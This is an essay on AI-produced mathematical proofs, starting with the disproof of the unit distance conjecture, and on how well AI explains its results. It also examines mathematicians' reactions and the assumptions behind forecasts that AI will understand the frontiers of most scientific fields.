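Equally spaced points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid does better if we choose its spacing well. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², every point far enough from the grid's edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, which gives about 8*n* pairs. We can get more by multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by further primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new one doubles the number of neighbours, to 32 for 1,105 and 64 for 32,045. But the primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow very quickly for most points to have all these neighbours.

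Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better. He thought that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) for large enough *n*. OpenAI's model disproved this in May 2026.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In the system of numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1, the prime 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Different combinations of such factors give different points on a circle. In larger number systems, one prime can split into many more factors, which gives many more combinations without a larger prime. The proof uses an infinite tower of these systems, a kind number theorists had known about since the 1960s. The tower keeps the other quantities that could cancel the gain under control.

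In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues simplified the model's proof and rewrote it in a few pages. The model had arranged for many primes to split at once, a step that took a delicate argument and that the mathematicians call "unnecessarily subtle". After reading the model's proof, Will Sawin realised that a single prime would be enough, and the short version uses the prime 101.

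Their version proves a weaker result to make the argument clearer. Its ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n*^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* is around 2 to the power 1.6 × 10³⁷. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, and it leaves the search for a larger exponent to others. OpenAI announced the result on 20 May, and by the next day someone had asked on MathOverflow how large the exponent could be. The reference list in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) includes an answer from 23 May and a separate paper by Sawin. The explanation worked by Thurston's standard, because people could use the idea.

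It is harder to judge how well the model explained its proof. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found the proof "quite well written up", but he read a version that people at OpenAI had used the company's programming agent, Codex, to make clearer. Thomas Bloom says that people improved the proof significantly, and Melanie Matchett Wood notes that the proof lacked proper references to closely related work.

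The case counts against drift. Shankar calls the proof very "human". Wood believes a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together a month earlier and asked them to look for one.

Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how much explaining a proof needs. He asks for the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could do without a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* possibilities, so he proposes a cost of roughly

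2^*k* + *t*

where *t* is the time the expert needs with the hints. The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. It is worth more than its one bit because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. A later hint, which he got from Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the whole series would be fairly short.

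The hints would not help a reader who had never seen these number systems. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, says the short proof is complete for someone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. A computer needs much more detail to check the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version that takes 14,831 lines, even though it assumes two earlier results.

### The papers of autumn 2026

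Wang suspected that if the short version had been longer, people would have been less willing to spend time on it and checking would have gone less smoothly. By September, OpenAI was publishing much longer proofs. Its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. The October release added hundreds of manuscripts at once.

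In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, makes the most specific complaint. He uses language models a lot and finds them helpful for proofs, references and code, but he is much less impressed by their exposition. He says each paragraph looks reasonable on its own, but together they lead to nothing. A model will explain elementary details at length and mention the key point only in passing.

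These are failures to choose what to leave out and what to emphasise, and they occur with mathematics that Idrissi already understands. That suggests a lag rather than drift, because with drift he would have found the key point and still not understood it.

Other mathematicians have had better experiences. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says that AI has given him a better understanding of ideas that interest him, and he calls it an amazing writing tool. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who asks a model questions can steer it towards what he doesn't know, whereas a reader of a finished manuscript can't. The Navier–Stokes agents and the model behind the October manuscripts were also used to prove theorems, and we can't tell from those papers how well the same models would explain the results if asked.

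In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Stan Letovsky thinks that clearer versions of such proofs may already be within reach. He wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how computers could understand programs. His system rewrote a program by finding familiar patterns and replacing each with a short reference to a library. He suggests doing the same to proofs, and measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its length given a shared library of definitions and theorems, whose contents don't count toward that length.

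Thurston had noticed the same effect with names. Once mathematicians had the word "manifold", they no longer had to write out a paragraph about equations, coordinates and ten determinants. But the length of a proof for a reader depends on what that reader already knows, so a proof that is short relative to everything in Mathlib can still be long for a particular mathematician. Letovsky acknowledges that comprehensibility may depend on more than size.

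### What people learn from AI explanations

Controlled trials show that AI can explain established knowledge to students very well. In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic in a class built around group work and another at home with a tutor based on GPT-4. The median gain on a test was more than twice as large with the AI tutor as in class, and most students spent less time with the tutor.

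The instructors had written the lesson, supplied worked solutions and told the model to reveal one step at a time, so people had already decided what to leave out and in what order to present the rest. The model adapted the explanation to each student and responded to mistakes.

Practising with AI can leave students worse at working without it. In a trial published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or without AI. Students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the no-AI group on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the hints version did 127% better on practice problems and about as well as the no-AI group on the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but produced no lasting benefit.

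A clear, correct explanation can also leave adults with shallow knowledge. In experiments that Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published in 2025, people who read a language model's summary of a topic later wrote thinner, less original advice about it than people who had followed web links. The summary readers had skipped the work of putting the facts together.

The models in the two school trials are old, and newer ones may teach better. The larger problem is that all of these studies used familiar material. No published trial seems to have measured how much specialists learn about a new result from an AI explanation compared with a colleague's. Such a trial would be hard to run, because detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 63 people in each group, and many research specialties don't have 126 members willing to spend an afternoon on it. A better design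 would have each specialist read AI explanations of some results and human explanations of others, then answer what-if questions about all of them.

AI companies have put more visible effort into explaining to students than to researchers. During 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all added settings that make a chatbot ask guiding questions instead of just giving answers. For research, OpenAI polished the unit distance paper and involved outside mathematicians, and Anthropic produced a version of its Riemann hypothesis code for readers, though few people will read its 300,000 lines. None of these steps measures whether specialists understand more afterward, and developers need such a measure before they can train models on it.

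### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that machines use but people don't know. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to find some of its concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

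The researchers treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity that distinguishes positions where AlphaZero follows a certain plan from positions where it rejects that plan. Most of these patterns were no use for teaching, so they kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose the right moves in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and discarded concepts that already appeared in human play.

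Four of the world's leading grandmasters then each solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in positions that used the same concepts, and solved a new set. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer. The study had no control group, and practice alone might have helped. But if the gains were due only to luck, the chance that all four would improve is at most one in 16.

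The study shows that people at the top of a field can learn something from a machine that has surpassed them. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker player could learn. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without any explanation in words. According to 72news.ru's summary of an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, their comments suggested that they partly understood the machine's intention. Kim points out that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where researchers would hardly be content to solve problems without being able to tell colleagues how.

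The same excerpt quotes Mario Krenn, the physicist who proposed testing machines by whether they can teach an expert. He expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, which he finds unacceptable because the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks tools that break a solution into manageable pieces could prevent this, and those tools could themselves be neural networks.

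Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises a similar worry about science as a whole. AI systems that mostly communicate with one another may have no reason to keep to human concepts, and their discoveries could be buried in output that nobody can interpret or use. The essay calls for AI systems built to explain findings. It also cites metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors can rely on it because clinical trials have shown that it works. People can therefore use knowledge they don't understand when they have an independent way to test it, though it will be harder to tell where it stops working.

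Mathematics has shown little sign of drift so far. The well-known AI proofs of 2026 extend human methods, and their length and poor organisation have caused more trouble than strange ideas. But mathematicians would be slow to notice drift, because the theorems that models prove are stated in human terms, while a new concept could be hidden under a meaningless name in thousands of files of code that nobody has read.

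### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months before the declaration.

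The medallists argue that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding and a sign of it. In the past, a solution to a famous problem nearly always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies use problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions without a proper account of the methods or of earlier work. In their declaration, the medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false statements like this "could destroy fertile ground". Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed it, compares an AI solution to being airlifted to the summit of Everest. Problems also train students, and ideas from AI need mathematicians who are willing to develop them. The medallists accept that AI could improve mathematical study, and say the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

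Collas (2026) had made a similar point in August in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematical work and human understanding as its product.

Thurston's career offers some support for the declaration. Early on he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a style that few outsiders could follow, and built up a backlog of unpublished results. Within a couple of years people were advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but the subject was hard to enter and newcomers saw little left to gain. He later took more care to share his way of thinking, and sent notes on a different subject to about 1,200 people. This is one man's recollection of one field, but AI can produce results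 far faster than a human can.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. They routinely use theorems they haven't digested, so he argues that relying on machine-checked ones extends their toolkit. Having to interpret AI proofs may even help them decide what is worth understanding. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery, and that nobody regrets that satellite navigation made the skill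 of finding longitude obsolete.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. He took differences of the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, then differences of those, and found that he eventually got a constant:

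7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

He didn't solve the problem, but having tried helped him understand polynomials much better later. He refused to sign the declaration because it makes conceptual understanding *the* primary goal. That describes some mathematicians, but he counts himself among the many who mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding as a means, and he doesn't want to call their temperament wrong. OpenAI gives him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

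In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues from the public's interest. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but prefer to experiment slowly because of what they would learn. He argues that if mathematicians' problems matter to the public, holding back solutions does harm, and if they don't, it is hard to say why the public should pay for the work. Anyone can study and generalise the techniques in a readable AI proof, and solved problems usually lead to deeper ones. He directs this argument at people who want to keep AI away from certain problems, which the declaration itself does not propose. He also says mathematicians have good reason to worry about their jobs, and that education and the survival of the community are important questions in their own right.

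Part of this dispute is about values, and better explanations wouldn't settle it. Nguyen can accept a theorem that nobody understands, but the medallists can't consider it finished. Other parts depend on whether people can read the proofs. Juhász's argument requires that they can, while the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements requires that they can't. Both would change if models learned to explain their results as well as they prove them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's, asks why anyone should assume that they won't. He adds that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so the medallists should also have called for changes to the profession's incentives.

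Clear explanations would do less to address the medallists' concern about students. Gowers could have read about differences of cubes in a book, but he credits his understanding to the hours he spent playing with them. If AI solves the problems that students would have practised on, someone will have to find other problems for them, or persuade students to work on solved ones without looking up the answers.

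## Forecasts for most fields, and the assumptions behind them

Mint treats the uproar among mathematicians as a preview of what could soon happen in many other sciences. That depends on whether AI systems can do there what they have done in mathematics. The case for expecting them to understand the frontier of most fields has four premises:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable.
2. Gains in fields with checkable answers will carry over to fields without them.
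3. Developers can obtain the data and know-how that the literature lacks.
4. No field needs something that only people can do.

The forecast covers only "most" fields, so it can still be right if the fourth premise has a few exceptions. It also doesn't need the second premise in fields where results are easy to check.

### Whether progress will continue

The strongest recent evidence for the first premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from researchers'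 use of AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the redacted details would help others go faster.

The usual objection is that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine whether automated researchers could overcome this. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The answer depends on a number *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the argument, *E* is all the research effort so far, and the efficiency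 of AI software grows as *E*^*r*. If AI does all the research, more efficient software means more researchers on the same chips, so

growth rate of *E* ∝ *E*^(*r* − 1)

By the time total effort has quadrupled, the growth rate has halved if *r* = 0.5 and doubled if *r* = 1.5. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation.

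Other things could get in the way, though. Experiments on AI need computing power, a large training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they lack direct evidence on time-consuming steps. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion.

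People may also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei has called for this, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Without such a decision, the first premise looks fairly safe for the next year or two. It doesn't require progress to accelerate, because ordinary progress would also satisfy it, though later.

### Whether gains carry over

METR's finding gives less support to the second premise because, as Infobae notes, the index behind it measures tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the improvement. The same doubt applies to most scientific benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra closed 86% of its predecessor's gap to a perfect score on research mathematics, but only 7% on a medical test. If each new model closed another 7% of the remaining gap on the medical test, it would take about 18 more models to get from Astra's 63% to 90%. One pair of models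 can't establish a trend, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

Hindustan Times quotes an insider at an AI company who says it is an "existential" question whether models with extraordinary scientific ability will also become generally competent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, is optimistic because of what the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson". In areas from chess to speech recognition, systems improved once researchers stopped telling them how to approach the task. OpenAI has therefore bet on building one model for everything. Google DeepMind has had success with specialised models, but its "co-scientist", released in May, uses several copies of its general Gemini model to propose and refine hypotheses.

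The bitter lesson supports the premise less than it may seem to. It is about how to build a system for a task, and chess and speech recognition both supply clear feedback, because a chess game has a result and a speech program's output can be checked against a transcript. The lesson doesn't imply that a model trained on theorems will get better at judging why a fishery collapsed.

Some direct evidence suggests that training in reasoning might carry over between fields. The DeepSeek model trained to reason at length did better than a related DeepSeek model in all four sciences that Song and colleagues tested, and training on protein-folding questions seems to have improved a Qwen model's reasoning elsewhere. Habits such as checking a calculation or trying a second approach could plausibly help in any subject, though they would help less with judging which field survey to trust.

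A second reply is that automated AI researchers could find better ways to train models on questions without checkable answers. But they would also need a way to tell whether a new method had worked. If progress is easy to measure only in mathematics and programming, they may mostly improve models' abilities in those fields. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it does so generally.

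### Missing data and uniquely human abilities

Data could become scarcer just as models need more of it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by practising on problems whose answers can be checked, but biology provides much less such feedback. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, guesses that taking data into account would push his forecast dates back a little.

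But specialists also work with limited data. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and more funding can't give economists more of them. An AI system that learned all it could from that dozen would still know very little about recessions, but economists know very little about them too. To understand a frontier as specialists do, a system needs only the data and unwritten know-how they already have, so the problem is mostly access.

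The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because we can always name an ability that machines haven't shown yet. In 2000, according to Mint, the mathematician Alain Connes said that the Millennium Prize problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". OpenAI's system has since solved one of them. Mint suggests that AI may lack the ability to invent a concept like imaginary numbers.

Connes's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what computers can never do. It is weaker evidence that they can do everything, because he was wrong about problems whose answers a computer can check. Harry Collins's claim that some knowledge comes only from taking part in a community has not had a comparable test. An anthropologist who lived in a village for two years may know things that she could not have learned any other way. But colleagues who have never been there understand her work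 well enough to criticise it, and this forecast only requires AI to understand it as well as they do. If the premise fails, it will probably fail in only a few specialties, so the forecast would still hold for most fields.

### What forecasters have predicted

No prominent forecast directly addresses whether AI will understand science. The closest ones concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the automation of AI research.

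The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

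This definition is stricter in some ways than the forecast about understanding, since it covers every occupation and limits the cost. But it is also looser, because a system could meet it while failing at the 10% of a scientist's tasks that require the most judgment.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system would almost certainly understand most research frontiers, so this is the closest published forecast to a "yes". Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately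 slows progress by much. If we gave that assumption a 60% chance of holding and ignored the cases where it fails, the range would fall to 21% to 39%.

Other predictions concern only AI research, which a system could do very well while knowing little about other fields, such as soil science. Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, says OpenAI wants a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028". This is a company's target rather than an estimate of what will probably happen. According to Chan and colleagues, tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. AI research is unusually easy to automate because nearly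 all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success.

Long-range forecasts are also very sensitive to wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. A question about "understanding" would probably produce an even wider range of answers. The forecasting site Metaculus tries to avoid this problem by using concrete criteria. Its criteria for the "first general AI system" include passing a long Turing test, assembling a complicated model car and passing an exam in 57 subjects, but the exam tests textbook knowledge.

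### How the forecasts have done

Several forecasters have already been too cautious. The first two rows below come from posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) and from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The third row comes from the spring 2026 survey, and the last from the AI Futures Project. The time horizon in the third row is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

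| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It happened |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 (median expert) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
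| AI speeds up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 | Under 4% (most aggressive model) | METR's estimates imply about 1.7-fold |

Forecasters have also expected faster progress than occurred. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario some of its members had published the year before. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that.

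Every row of the table concerns mathematics, software or AI research, so these errors show that experts underestimated progress where answers are easy to check. They may also have underestimated progress in ecology, or they may have been about right. To apply the same correction to every field and move all the forecasts earlier, we would have to assume the second premise.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, so the autumn's mathematical results do not seem to have been the main cause of the latest revisions. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The new forecasts aren't independent of one another. If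 several groups revise their dates because of the same report, their agreement adds little to the report itself, and most of the report's best evidence is secret.

### Which fields might come first

If AI needs checkable answers, written knowledge and plentiful data to understand the frontier of a field, we can guess the order in which it will understand different fields. Nobody has measured most of these factors across fields, so the entries below are rough judgments.

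| Field | Cost of checking an answer | Share of knowledge in writing | Supply of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very low for a formal proof | High | Models can generate their own |
| Theoretical physics | Low for calculations, high for claims about nature | High | Ample from calculation, scarce from new experiments |
| Chemistry | Moderate, often hours or days per reaction | Medium | Large, but short of failed reactions |
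| Molecular biology | Fairly high, often weeks per experiment | Medium | Huge for DNA sequences, small for deliberate changes to cells |
| Medicine | Very high, often years per trial | Medium | Large, but private and hard to interpret |
| Earth science and ecology | Low for weather, very high for ecosystems | Medium | Large from satellites, thin from field sites |
| Social science | Very high, and often disputed | Fairly high | Large on everyday behaviour, tiny on rare events |

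The table suggests that AI will reach the frontiers of these fields roughly in the order of its rows. A majority is four of the seven fields, so the forecast would come true when AI reaches the fourth, molecular biology. Success in mathematics and theoretical physics alone would not be enough.

There is good evidence only for the top of the table, and the order below that is mostly conjecture. Mathematics was plainly the first field to be disrupted. Mint calls theoretical physics the science most ripe for similar disruption. It quotes the Cambridge physicist David Tong as saying that physicists now obviously turn to a language model for calculations, which wasn't true three months earlier.

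Differences within a field may be larger than differences between fields. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, while an ecologist may wait decades to learn whether a forest has recovered. AI models have outperformed leading conventional weather forecasts on most measures since 2023, though predicting the weather is not the same as understanding it. Economic theory has more in common with mathematics than with the study of voters. GPT-5's ability also varied widely within chemistry.

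The order also depends on the assumption that what matters most is how easily answers can be checked, which is true for training models to solve problems. If careful reading turns out to account for more of what specialists understand, social science could move up several places. It could also move up because the test's passing grade is the average mark that specialists get on one another's questions, which will be low in a field whose members disagree about the right answers.

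### Questions that would settle it

A useful forecasting question needs a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer. To forecast understanding itself, we could ask whether a single AI system will match specialists in at least four of these seven fields by 31 December 2029.

The organisers would finalise a list of specialties in 2027 and later draw five from each field at random. In each specialty, ten practitioners would each write 30 new questions, including many hypotheticals and questions about current disputes, and answer 30 written by the others. The AI system would answer all 300. Two other specialists would mark every answer without knowing who or what had written it.

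To pass in a field, the system would have to match the specialists' average mark and give no more than eight ridiculous answers out of 1,500. Eight or fewer would show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate of ridiculous answers is under 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would meet this limit about two times in three. The 1% ceiling is ten times the one proposed at the start, but it makes the exam affordable. The system and the specialists would give 21,000 answers in total, and marking them at $10 per judgment would cost $420,000.

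A second question, with the same deadline, would test whether systems that understand more also explain better. Eight systems of different strengths would take the exam and then explain recent results to specialists who hadn't seen those results. Each specialist would read explanations from several systems, without knowing which system wrote which explanation, and answer what-if questions about each result. The answer would be "yes" if the systems' exam scores and their readers' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.64, which eight unrelated pairs of scores would reach about one time in 20. A "yes" would not show that understanding causes good explanations, since the companies with the strongest models may also work hardest on making their models' explanations readable.

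The third question is whether, by 31 December 2027, a model will be able to identify which experiments it can predict. This question could be answered sooner, using experimental results. Laboratories would register 400 planned experiments in molecular biology and 400 in ecology. A model and a group of specialists would each predict the results and give a confidence level for each prediction. For each field, the organisers would compare the model's accuracy on its 60 most confident predictions with the specialists' accuracy on theirs. The answer would be "yes" if the model was at least as accurate in both fields.

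This would be a good test of the second premise because neither field has an easy way to check predictions, and no results could leak into the training data before the experiments took place. In SciPredict, models could not identify which results they would predict correctly, though experts could. The organisers would have to screen the list for experiments with obvious outcomes, since predicting 60 of those correctly would require little knowledge of biology.
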